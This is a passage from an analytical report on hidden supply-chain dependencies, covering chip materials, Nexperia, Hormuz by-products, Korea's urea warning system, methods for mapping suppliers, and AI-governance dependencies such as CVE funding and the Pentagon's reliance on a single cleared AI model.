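Lists also tend to reflect the last crisis. The 2021 review opens with medical supplies and car chips, which had just run short. Neon entered the 2024 review after the invasion of Ukraine. The 2026 chapter gives rare earths the most prominence because Chinese export controls had shut factories the previous spring. Responding to a recent crisis is reasonable when the same supplier is likely to fail again. The earthquake wrecked the Renesas site at Naka, for example, and ten years later, in March 2021, a fire stopped car-chip production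 there. But a list built this way will always omit problems that have not yet caused a crisis.

The economist Diane Coyle argues in *The Hidden Chokepoints Threatening the Global Economy* (2026) that people inside an industry usually know about its dependencies, but policymakers rarely follow the trade press, where trouble tends to surface first. Her example is bicycles, most of which need components from one Japanese company, Shimano.

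This can't be the whole explanation, because Commerce staff did read the trade press in 2021. Their chapter cites a February article in Semiconductor Engineering, "Shortages, Challenges Engulf Packaging Supply Chain", as a source for what advanced packaging is. The three packaging risks they listed don't include the shortage in the headline.

### Disasters that incubate

The sociologist Barry Turner studied how organisations can have evidence of a coming disaster without recognising it. For a 1976 paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, he analysed official inquiries into three British disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local people had complained about the heap for years.

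In Turner's account, a disaster begins in a period that seems normal, when people share beliefs about what is dangerous and think their precautions are adequate. During the next stage, which he called incubation, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but nobody puts them together. Different organisations hold different pieces of the information, a more visible problem distracts people, and insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders who seem not to understand the business. Eventually some event exposes the danger. The damage and the rescue follow, and people revise their beliefs only afterwards.

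The substrate shortage fits much of this pattern. The evidence was scattered among trade reports, the fires at Unimicron and comments that several companies sent to the Commerce Department in spring 2021, while the more visible shortage of car chips drew attention to chip factories. Officials then seem to have changed their minds slowly, since the American awards for substrates came so late.

Turner's account fits the substrate makers less well. They knew that capacity was tight but feared being left with empty factories. Collecting all the evidence in one office would have helped officials, but it would not have paid for a factory.

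His method also has a weakness. It starts from disasters, and after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find scattered warnings. To judge how much such warnings mean, the investigator would also have to count the times they piled up and no disaster followed. The neon shortage that TECHCET forecast for late 2016 is one such case.

### Who gets credit for prevention

A minister who does understand a warning still has to spend money on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) examines whether voters reward such spending. It uses county results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 to test whether the president's party did better in a county when it had received more federal money for natural disaster relief or for preparation.

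Voters rewarded the incumbent party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced future damage by about $15. Government spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and roughly $195 million a year on preparedness.

Presidents do not hand out relief at random, so some of the apparent reward could reflect where they chose to send it. The $15 is also an average for measures against storms and floods, so it is weak evidence for the value of stockpiling a gas. The difference in incentives probably does apply to stockpiles, because a shortage that never happens is even harder to see than a flood that a levee held back.

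Suppose, with invented figures, that a stockpile costs $10 million a year and prevents a $1 billion loss that has a 5% chance of happening in any year. It saves $50 million a year on average, five times its cost. But there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that nothing happens in a four-year term, in which case the politician who funded the stockpile will have spent $40 million with no visible benefit.

Companies have the same problem. The White House economists illustrate it with an island whose only petrol station depends on one supply ship. Extra storage would protect everyone on the island if the ship broke down, but the station would have to pay for it, and higher prices during the shortage would offset some of its lost sales. In a competitive market, a firm that ignores such risks can charge less in normal times and drive out more careful rivals.

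Politicians do get credit for some kinds of prevention, such as a new factory, which creates jobs and gives them an opening ceremony. The 2024 review lists new plants and their towns, along with a total of $446 billion in announced private investment in chips and electronics. This may help explain why governments found it easier to subsidise chip factories than to stockpile what those factories use.

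### Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents. A car can contain hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. The ministry feared that the company's management was moving technology and production out of Europe, which might leave Europe without the chips in an emergency.

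On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent about 70% of its output to China for packaging, so the ban stopped most of its finished chips from reaching foreign customers. Carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. China began to allow exemptions in November, after the American and Chinese presidents met, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November.

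Several governments had raised concerns about Nexperia, mostly over its ownership. In 2022 Britain had ordered it to sell a chip factory in Wales on national security grounds, and in December 2024 the United States had put its owner, Wingtech, on a trade blacklist. These warnings were about technology leaving for China, and the Dutch order was a response to that danger.

American officials had separately warned about the supply of simple, older types of chip. The 2024 review reports that manufacturers often could not tell where these chips came from, and that China accounted for 30% of the value added worldwide in chip assembly, testing and packaging. The Commerce Department had also surveyed suppliers and users of the older chips, and the White House chapter reports that 44% of them did not know whether their products contained any made in China.

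Neither warning described a European government acting to secure its chip supply and losing much of it within a week. The ministry clearly knew that Nexperia's products mattered, since that was the legal basis for its order, but it seems to have given too little weight to the packaging plant in China. Nexperia could look Chinese or European depending on whether an official considered who owned its wafer factories or where they were, and neither fact would have shown the official where the chips became usable.

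The carmakers had less excuse for being surprised, because a shortage of cheap chips had stopped assembly lines in 2021 and cut production by an estimated total of nearly four million vehicles.

### Sulphur, fertiliser and helium

Governments had spent decades preparing for an interruption to oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Countries in the International Energy Agency, founded after the 1973 oil embargo, must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. The strait's closure in 2026 also held up goods that governments had done much less to plan for.

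Sulphur, ammonia, urea and helium all come from the oil and gas industry. Refineries and gas plants remove sulphur from fuel and sell it. Fertiliser makers turn natural gas into ammonia and urea. Chip factories and hospital scanners need helium for cooling, and Qatar, one of its two largest producers, separates it from natural gas. Like neon, sulphur and helium are by-products, so their supply responds little to price.

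In late April, Coyle described how the shortage could spread. Copper producers in Chile need sulphuric acid, which can't be made without sulphur, and more expensive fertiliser was likely to raise food prices later in the year. She thought policymakers had been caught off guard again.

But people had warned about each of these goods. In 2022 the geographer Mark Maslin and two colleagues forecast a large shortage of sulphur by 2040, because as the world burns less oil, it will refine less. Helium had an even closer precedent in June 2017, when Qatar temporarily shut its helium plants after neighbouring countries closed their borders to it.

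| Good | Earlier warning | Expected or actual cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sulphur | Maslin and colleagues, 2022 | Less oil refining as countries cut emissions |
| Sulphuric acid | Chip companies, in the 2024 review | Too few American sources of the purest grades |
| Fertiliser | Record prices in 2022 | War in Ukraine and sanctions |
| Helium | Shutdown in Qatar, 2017 | Blockade by neighbouring countries |
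| Helium | The 2021 review | An existing shortage, with output tied to natural gas |

None of these warnings was about the closure of the strait. But officials did not need to predict the cause of a shortage to benefit from them, because a stock of helium lasts just as long whether a blockade, a war or a breakdown has stopped the supply.

The American government reduced its protection against helium shortages even though officials knew about the country's dependency on the gas. The White House review recorded a shortage in June 2021. The following year the US Geological Survey dropped helium from the list of critical minerals, and in June 2024 the government completed the sale of its helium reserve in Texas. Both decisions had a rationale, since the United States is a large exporter of helium and Congress had required the sell-off since 1996.

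### One warning among thousands

Earlier warnings like the one above are easy to list once the shortage has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%, based on the same passage. People who learn the result also tend to give more weight to the facts pointing towards it.

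Roberta Wohlstetter had made a related argument about intelligence in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American analysts had signs of the Japanese attack in 1941, but these were mixed with many signs pointing elsewhere, and they could tell which ones mattered only after the attack.

Supply-chain officials face a lot of noise. According to the Department of Commerce, more than 86% of American goods industries depend on inputs from other industries with medium-high or high risk, and nearly 38% rely heavily on products from a single country. A warning that covers 86% of industries gives an official no reason to start with any one of them. In many such warnings, analysts also label a material critical without considering what users could replace it with, an error the White House economists call the "strategic materials fallacy".

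A fairer test is to ask how much a list written before the event would have helped. Commerce's survey of chip companies produced a list of 84 items, made up of six gases that were hard to obtain and 78 wet chemicals of concern. Two of them, helium and sulphuric acid, were among the goods that the closure of Hormuz put at risk. An official who picked two items at random would have had about one chance in 3,500 of choosing that pair. The survey did give some guidance, because sulphuric acid was one of the two chemicals that companies mentioned most.

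The hindsight objection is therefore strong against the claim that somebody should have picked out neon in 2015. A government that stocked up that year would have bought near the peak, shortly before the price collapsed. The objection is much weaker for intravenous fluids, where the same company had failed in the same way seven years earlier, and for helium from Qatar. In both cases the supply had already stopped once, so officials did not have to find one signal among thousands.

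Commerce could have shortened the list of 84 items without guessing which would fail. At little extra cost, it could have asked the companies about stocks and qualification times for each item, and the answers would probably have ruled out most of them.

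## Methods for finding overlooked dependencies, and how well they work

Monica Gorman, who advised the White House on manufacturing until January 2025, testified that mandatory surveys typically give a "moment-in-time" picture of supply chains that keep changing (*Written Testimony of Dr. Monica J. Gorman*, 2025). Governments and researchers have tried to do better by making firms report regularly, watching trade data for signs of trouble, reconstructing who supplies whom from other records, or starting from an essential service and asking what could stop it.

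### Reporting duties

Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a *dependency register*, a list of what an organisation relies on and what its suppliers rely on in turn. Firms must keep the register up to date. Each firm records its contracts for technology services and, where a service supports a critical function, the important subcontractors.

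Supervisors then combine the registers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisors assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They notified the providers they judged critical, heard any objections and published the final list on 18 November 2025. The list has 19 providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

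This method could have found the pigment plant shared by the pencil factory's paint and eraser firms. If both firms had filed registers, the plant's name would have appeared in each. They would have had to identify the plant in the same way, which is why DORA requires standard company codes.

The best-known names on the EU list probably surprised no one, so the registers will be useful mainly for identifying obscure subcontractors. Designating a provider as critical lets supervisors examine how it manages its risks, but banks remain just as dependent on it, because designation doesn't give them a second provider or extend the time they could survive without it.

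Under its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, Japan collects different information. According to *Reconsidering Supply Chains and Industrial Policy from the Economic Security Perspective* (Todo, 2025), companies that receive subsidies must in return report their purchases and stocks of critical products. Ministers can also request information from other producers, importers and sellers, who must make an effort to answer. The stock figures help officials estimate time to survive, which they cannot do from a list of contracts. But the government has to decide that a product is critical before it can collect this information.

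Drug manufacturers in the United States must tell the FDA about disruptions that could lead to shortages. Lyons (2026), in *Drug Supply Shortages*, summarises a study of how often shortages followed these reports from 2017 to 2021. The study counted a shortage when purchases of a drug fell by at least a third within six months. Shortages followed 13.7% of the reports, compared with 4.1% for similar drugs without a report. In the first months of Covid-19, the figures were 34.2% and 9.5%.

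A shortage was therefore more than three times as likely after a report, but about six in seven reports were not followed by one. In some of those cases, the report may have prevented a shortage by giving the FDA or the manufacturer time to find other supplies. The reporting duty also has limited reach. Gorman notes that the FDA knows which plants make finished drugs and their active ingredients, but has no comprehensive information on who makes the chemicals used to produce those ingredients.

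### South Korea's early-warning list

Diesel vehicles use urea solution, which reduces nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. On 15 October 2021 China, short of coal and electricity, began inspecting urea before export, which in practice stopped the trade. South Korea bought 97.6% of its industrial urea from China. Fennell (2021), in *From "Clean Diesel" to "No Diesel"*, estimated that about two million diesel cars and two million lorries would stop running without urea.

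Korean diplomats and trade officials learned of the Chinese measure but dismissed it as a fertiliser problem, according to *Another Element Export Restriction, Growing China Risk*, a critical opinion column in Asia Economy. The Korean foreign minister met his Chinese counterpart two weeks later and did not raise it. When the government did react, it flew in 20,000 litres of urea solution from Australia on military aircraft, enough for about 48 minutes at the country's usual rate of about 600,000 litres a day.

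By 18 November the five largest producers were making more each day than the country used, and the government said the market was stabilising. It also announced a warning system, which Moon describes in *Government to Manage 20 Key Items Including Magnesium... Early Warning System Activated*. Officials would start with 3,000 to 4,000 products that the country mostly imported, rank them by foreign dependence and urgency, and check the riskiest most often. Embassies and the trade promotion agency would report unusual events abroad. Twenty products, including magnesium and tungsten, got priority.

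Trade data alone would have been a poor guide to urea. Kwon, in *Industrial Research Institute*, reports a screening that found 1,088 vulnerable imports from China, of which urea was only one.

The first serious test came in late 2023. That September, after a report that China was restricting urea again, South Korea's finance ministry predicted no disruption and pointed to the reserves it had built since 2021, according to Daum's *China's restriction on urea exports won't cause shortage in Korea*. On 30 November Chinese customs held up a shipment to a Korean company. South Korea then had three months' supply. By 15 December it had 6.8 months' supply, Asia Economy reported, though this included urea that companies had ordered but not yet received.

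South Korea got through 2023 much better than 2021, mainly because it had stocks and bought more quickly. It was much less successful at reducing its dependence on China. Government figures quoted by The Korea Times (2023) put China's share at 71.2% in 2021, 66.5% in 2022 and over 90% in 2023. These figures seem to cover a wider range of urea than the 97.6%, but the rebound is clear. Importers had gone back to the cheaper supplier, as neon buyers did after 2015, and a warning list could not prevent this. Urea from elsewhere cost 10–20% more, mostly because of transport (Park and Kang, 2023, *South Korea to support urea purchases outside China, boost reserves*).

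The government then offered to support purchases from other countries. *South Korea to launch $7.6 bn supply chain fund, make urea locally* (Kang and Park, 2023) reports that it also planned to produce urea domestically and set up a supply-chain fund of up to 10 trillion won ($7.6 billion). China's share fell to 13% in the first five months of 2024, according to The Korea Times (2024), so another customs delay that June had little effect.

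In March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed, the country had 2.8 months' supply and 99.5% of filling stations were selling urea solution as usual, according to Asia Economy's *Stable Supply of Diesel Exhaust Fluid*. Financial News (2026) reported that the government announced a release from its reserves in April. In 2023, the finance ministry had named the Middle East as one alternative to China. The stocks helped in both crises, but buying from the Gulf would have helped only in the first.

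The warning system itself has had more problems. Ministries entered data by hand and shared them poorly, and work on a computerised version began only in July 2025. Two months later, a fire halted that work, which depended on a single government data centre. Asia Economy's *Maritime Supply Chain Emergency* reports that the project's budget then fell from 1.87 billion won to 492 million, roughly $350,000, and that a pilot is planned for the second half of 2026.

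The larger problem is the number of alarms, which more computing may not solve. The system covers about 9,200 imported products, and each month 20–25% of them, or around 2,000, show a new warning or a sharp rise in risk. If each took half a day to check, the work would occupy about 50 officials full-time.

The Commerce Department's SCALE tool has a similar purpose. Gorman describes more than 40 indicators, including substitutability and expected recovery time, for 431 industries. But the tool relies on customs codes and shares their weaknesses.

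### Reconstructing the supply network

In countries with VAT records like Hungary's, researchers can map domestic supply links directly. Bank payments can provide a similar map. These records cost governments little to collect because they already exist for another purpose, but access to them raises privacy problems. They usually don't show what a payment was for, and they mostly omit links to foreign suppliers.

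Elsewhere, researchers have to infer the links. They take a set of known supplier–customer pairs, hide some of them, and train a program on the rest to recognise features that make a link likely. They then test how well it finds the hidden pairs. *Reconstructing production networks using machine learning* (Mungo, Lafond and colleagues, 2023) found that this worked very well on three datasets, with industry, location and size as the most useful features. When the program was trained on one dataset and tested on another, it did much worse, though still better than chance. The method is therefore likely to be less accurate for a government that has no network data of its own to train on.

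High measured accuracy can also be misleading because real links are rare. The 2019 Hungarian network had 243,399 firms and 1.1 million links, so only about one in 54,000 possible supplier–customer pairs was real. A program that found 90% of the real links and wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 of the other pairs would flag about 60 false links for every real one it found.

| | Test with equal numbers of real and false pairs | Whole Hungarian network |
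| --- | --- | --- |
| Real links found | 90% | 90% (990,000) |
| False links flagged | 0.1% of false pairs | 0.1% of false pairs (59 million) |
| Chance that a flagged link is real | 99.9% | 1.6% |

The program is equally good in both columns. The first column alone would be an excellent research result, but if an official used the program on the whole economy, 60 of every 61 links it flagged would not exist.

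Industry and location are also weak evidence about an unusual supplier. An analyst might infer from them that a substrate maker buys from some chemical company, but could hardly identify the one whose resin nobody else can match.

Another method is to have language models read company filings, news and trade journals and extract statements about who supplies whom. The Air Force's disappointing test of commercial mapping tools is a reason to check any such product before relying on it. A better model will make fewer mistakes with the same documents, but it cannot extract a link that nobody has written down, and it may invent a plausible name when the documents give none.

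Language models could be quite useful for finding dependencies known only to specialists. Trade publications covered Ukrainian neon in 2015 and substrate shortages in 2019, but few officials have time to read every trade journal. Tests on past cases can overstate how well this works. A model trained on text from after 2022 has already learned that neon ran short, so its flagging neon in articles from 2015 proves little. A fair test would use a model trained only on earlier text, or record a model's warnings today and wait to see whether they prove correct.

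Even a good map does not show how much damage a stoppage would do. Todo cites a simulation by Inoue and Todo in which Japan loses 80% of its imports from China. Output falls by about 8% if the stoppage lasts four weeks, but by about 40% if it lasts two months. The short-run damage is considerably smaller if firms can turn to suppliers to which they already have an indirect connection. Todo thinks the two-month figure may be too high, because in reality firms would find other suppliers and materials.

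Inoue and Todo's earlier simulation of the 2011 earthquake estimated the production lost through supply links at about 100 times the direct loss. Carvalho and colleagues' model implied that those links only about doubled the damage to GDP growth. The studies measure somewhat different things, but a gap that large should make officials cautious about any single simulation.

### Working backwards from a lost function

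A *reverse stress test* starts with the loss of something essential and works backward to possible causes, whereas an ordinary stress test usually starts with a cause, such as an earthquake or a trade war, and calculates the effects. British financial regulators have used a related method since 2022, requiring banks and insurers to identify their important services, decide how long customers could tolerate losing each one, and map the people, technology and suppliers it depends on.

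Taiyin Yang, a former manufacturing executive at the drug company Gilead, recommended much the same questions for industry. The National Academy of Engineering's *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025) records the advice as "how many days, how many hours, can you do without". Companies then need another way to operate.

Suppose Korean officials had tried this in 2020 with ambulances. A diesel ambulance needs fuel, tyres, a crew and urea solution. Tyres last for months and the government holds oil reserves, but the solution runs out much sooner. It is made from purified water and urea, and the urea comes almost entirely from China. Officials could have found this dependency by asking four questions: what an ambulance needs, which supply runs out first, what that supply is made from, and where the ingredients come from. They would then not have mistaken urea for a purely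 agricultural concern.

The method takes much less work if officials trace only the inputs whose time to recover is longer than their time to survive. If every item has ten inputs, tracing all of them through four tiers means asking about 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 items. If only two of every ten inputs meet that condition, officials who trace only those two at each step ask about 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150 items.

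A mistake near the top can therefore hide everything below it. If the ambulance service wrongly believed it had a year's supply of urea solution, nobody would ask where the urea came from. The test also needs people who know the answers, so suppliers' secrecy is still an obstacle, though officials have to persuade far fewer suppliers. Tests of separate services can miss a shared supplier unless somebody compares the results. For example, two hospitals may each count on the same backup manufacturer, which can't serve both.

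### The four chip materials

The table applies each method to the four materials as if a government had used it before the trouble began. The results are judgements, since nobody tested the methods this way.

| Method | Packaging resin | Build-up film and substrates | Neon | High-purity quartz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty on chip companies and their suppliers | Yes, if it reached substrate makers | Would have named the suppliers but missed the shortage | Yes, if it covered materials used up in production | Yes, if it reached crucible makers |
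| Early warning from trade data | Probably not | Probably not | Only with a separate code | No |
| Tax or payment records | In Japan, but without foreign customers | In Japan or Taiwan, but only in part | Mostly no, because neon crossed borders | No, because the United States has no VAT |
| Reverse stress test | Probably | Suppliers yes, shortage only if the test included a surge in orders | Probably | Probably |

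Reverse stress tests perform best, partly because hindsight makes it easy to choose the right questions. A real panel in 2020 might have treated the lithography laser as a machine that factories already owned and never asked what gas it used. The reporting duty has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide whether a laser's gas belongs in the register.

The methods would probably work better together. Governments could use a reverse stress test to identify which suppliers need a reporting duty, then check those suppliers' registers to see whether several services rely on the same plant. Trade data are more useful for watching a product already on the list than for finding a new one.

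### A mapping bill without money

The US Congress has considered making the Commerce Department's supply-chain work permanent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Promoting Resilient Supply Chains Act of 2025* (2025) explains the Senate's version, in which a working group of federal agencies would assess critical supply chains and look for gaps. The group would also choose which industries and goods count as critical, and revise that choice every four years. Companies could submit information voluntarily, with protection from disclosure laws. In this version, though, the duties would end after ten years.

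The bill authorises no new funds. The Congressional Budget Office expected the assessments and reports to cost less than $500,000 over 2025–2030, because agencies were already doing most of the work. The bill would therefore protect that work from being dropped, but it would not pay for much new searching. Voluntary reporting also does not remove the commercial reasons for silence that the Pentagon encountered.

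Both chambers have approved the idea in separate bills, but neither bill has become law. The House passed its version by voice vote on 28 April 2025, and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on 26 June, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. The Senate bill has been waiting in the House since July 2025. Another tracker, Congress Docket, lists the last action on it as a Senate committee hearing on 26 March 2026. Both bills will lapse if neither becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier version passed the House by 390 votes to 19 in May 2024 but did not become law.

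### Arguments against government mapping

Stoppages cost companies money, so companies have a reason to guard against them, and some do. The quartz companies and their customers held stocks before Hurricane Helene, and Amazon's chief scientist told the National Academy's forum that the company keeps most products in more than one warehouse. Those warehouses protect against failures within Amazon's own network, but if the only factory making a product stops, they help only until they are empty.

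The Senate Commerce Committee cites estimates that more than 90% of American companies lack a full view of their supply chains. They may not pay for a better one because much of the benefit would go to others, which is also why the island petrol station would not pay for extra storage. Todo adds that information about political risks is expensive to gather and easily spreads to competitors. Todo also cites a model by Capponi and colleagues in which a monopoly supplier builds too little spare capacity because it keeps its market power in a shortage. These results are theoretical, but the Korean importers' return to Chinese urea fits them well. The case for government involvement is strongest in gathering information, because one search can serve many firms.

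A complete map could also help an enemy choose targets, as American planners tried to do with German ball bearings. Including Spruce Pine adds little danger, since anyone can read about the town in a book, but including a plant that nobody has publicly identified adds more. Governments can limit the danger by keeping the map confidential and giving each company only the part it needs. Officials could tell the pencil factory that two of its suppliers share a plant without naming the plant or its other customers. These limits make the map safer but slower to use, and the central database would still be a target for theft.

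False alarms are the most practical objection. Devesa and two colleagues (2026, *McKinsey Global Institute*) call a product vulnerable if it meets at least two of three conditions: it is critical to the economy, comes from a few suppliers, or comes from geopolitically distant countries. Their list covers more than $4 trillion of goods, nearly a quarter of world imports, and includes rare gases and smartphones. McKinsey advises companies on such risks, so it has an interest in finding many of them, but the Korean system flags a similar proportion every month.

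Responding to a false alarm costs far less if officials ask a company about its stocks than if they build a factory. Suppose an inquiry costs $10,000, 13.7% of alarms are real, as with the American drug reports, and an inquiry prevents one real shortage in ten. Each inquiry then has a 1.37% chance of preventing a shortage, so it pays for itself if the average shortage costs more than about $730,000. A national shortage of urea or intravenous fluids would easily exceed that, but a shortage of one shade of pencil paint might not. Todo's point about underinvestment is a stronger argument for cheap inquiries than for subsidizing every product on the list.

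In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, the political scientist Farrell (2026) raises a problem that better data would not solve. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan argue that governments have come to see the world economy as a set of chokepoints to control or to deny to rivals. When one country builds up its power over others, the others feel threatened and do the same, which leaves everyone less secure. For example, American pressure keeps ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, from selling them to China. Congress is considering wider limits, and China could respond by withholding rare earths.

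A table with invented payoffs shows how the trap works. Each country decides whether to build up the power to cut off the other.

| | B holds back | B builds up power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +2 |
| A builds up power | A: +2, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Whatever B does, A gets a better result by building up its power (+2 instead of 0, or −3 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both build up their power and each gets −3, when each could have had 0.

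Mapping can contribute to this process, because studying what a country needs from its rivals also helps identify what they need from it. Officials who habitually look for hostile intent can also misread ordinary disruptions. In December 2023 the Asia Economy column accused China of using urea as a weapon, while South Korea's trade ministry attributed the delay to higher demand inside China.

Farrell's argument applies much less to stockpiles. Three months of urea in a Korean warehouse gives South Korea no power over China. Stockpiling can still do some harm if many countries buy at once. Panic buying helped drive up the price of neon in 2015. Buying slowly before a crisis avoids most of that harm.

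## Hidden dependencies behind AI governance

The laws, purchasing rules and export controls that governments apply to AI depend on databases, cloud companies, other firms' models and the makers of a few machines. Officials know most of these suppliers by name, but they have often overlooked how little backup there is if one fails.

### One contract for the world's list of software flaws

People who secure AI systems need to know which flaws the software contains, and a shared name for each flaw helps. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has provided these names since 1999 by numbering publicly known flaws in software and hardware. Security scanners, patching tools and official alerts use the numbers to match reports of the same flaw.

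MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE catalogue of cyber vulnerabilities for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. Existing entries would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). CISA then extended the contract for eleven months. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and already included an option to extend to March 2026.

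CISA and MITRE disagree about what went wrong. In CISA's official account, *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman blames "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed, and denies that money was short. MITRE's vice-president wrote that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that money was at least part of the problem. The catalogue kept running, but an unsigned contract could have stopped it just as surely as a lack of funding.

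MITRE maintained the CVE catalogue under one contract, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the US government had been its sole funder throughout. The catalogue had looked well protected because 453 organisations around the world could assign CVE numbers, but they all fed into that one catalogue. Counting them would have been as misleading as counting Honda's three suppliers of electronic systems, which all bought chips from Naka.

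Officials knew about this dependency, because CISA funded the programme and federal contract documents gave the expiry date. Pete Allor, a member of the catalogue's board, told CSO (2026), a security trade publication, that the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget. By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the programme had reportedly moved to a protected line in that budget. Minutes from the CVE Board (2026) record an assurance in January that there was no "funding cliff" in March and that planning extended well beyond that month.

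That is a real improvement, but outsiders cannot verify it. A board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused. One of CSO's sources called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Without seeing the terms, companies and foreign governments cannot tell when the contract will next expire or how much warning they would get.

Some of them have looked for backups. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own vulnerability database, and some Europeans want EU law to refer to European identifiers instead of CVE numbers. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the EU database is based on CVE numbers, so for now a halt at MITRE would affect both. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers to use if the system faltered. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026,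 or about 260 a day. At that rate, a reserve of 1,000 numbers would last about four days if everyone had to draw on it.

The catalogue also faces a surge in demand like the one that caught the substrate makers unprepared. The forecast for 2026 is 96,000 entries, up from roughly 40,000 in 2024, largely because AI tools now find flaws so quickly. CISA has responded with a plan to improve the catalogue's governance, participation, data systems and records.

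There is less agreement about who should pay. The Institute for Security and Technology wants governments, philanthropies and industry to share the cost of a successor with international governance. CISA argues that it should keep the lead because private organisations would have conflicts of interest. More funders would protect the catalogue from one government's budget disputes, but not from a failure at MITRE if MITRE still ran everything. A planned amendment in Congress would write CISA's role into the 2027 defence law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials had warned against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt. A legal mandate would make the programme harder to abandon, but somebody would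 still have to fund it and sign the contract on time.

### One model on the classified network

In July 2025 DoD gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But for some time only Anthropic's model, Claude, could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). An official counting contracts would have missed this dependency. In DoD's terms Claude was a single source rather than a sole source, because other companies made comparable models but none had qualified.

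Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed Claude's classified uses as intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. Other companies' products also relied on Claude. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) describes how Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic was therefore a second-tier supplier to Maven's users.

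Pentagon leaders seem to have grasped their dependence on Anthropic's AI only in January 2026, although it was on record in the department's own contract. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, took it as a sign that the company might restrict access, and wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during the next operation. By his account, telling the defense secretary produced "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Fortune, 2026).

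Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and, according to CBS News, argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. On 27 February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves such penalties for companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei. By Amodei's account, the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. That threat implied that the government needed Claude, which contradicted the Pentagon's treatment of it as a security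 risk.

The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude, and American forces kept using Anthropic's products in the war with Iran during that time. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition took.

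Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing the model would take minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it would take far longer. Palantir also had to rebuild prompts and workflows. OpenAI had agreed terms for classified use by early March, yet on 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved. Maven had switched months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September, seven months after the order. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that Michael thought being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

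Michael was a party to the quarrel and had reason to present the replacement as a success, but his admission is more credible because it counts against the department. The same problem could arise with any vendor. If the only cleared model had come from a company that went bankrupt or fell behind its rivals, the Pentagon would have needed just as many months to replace it, possibly without the old supplier's help.

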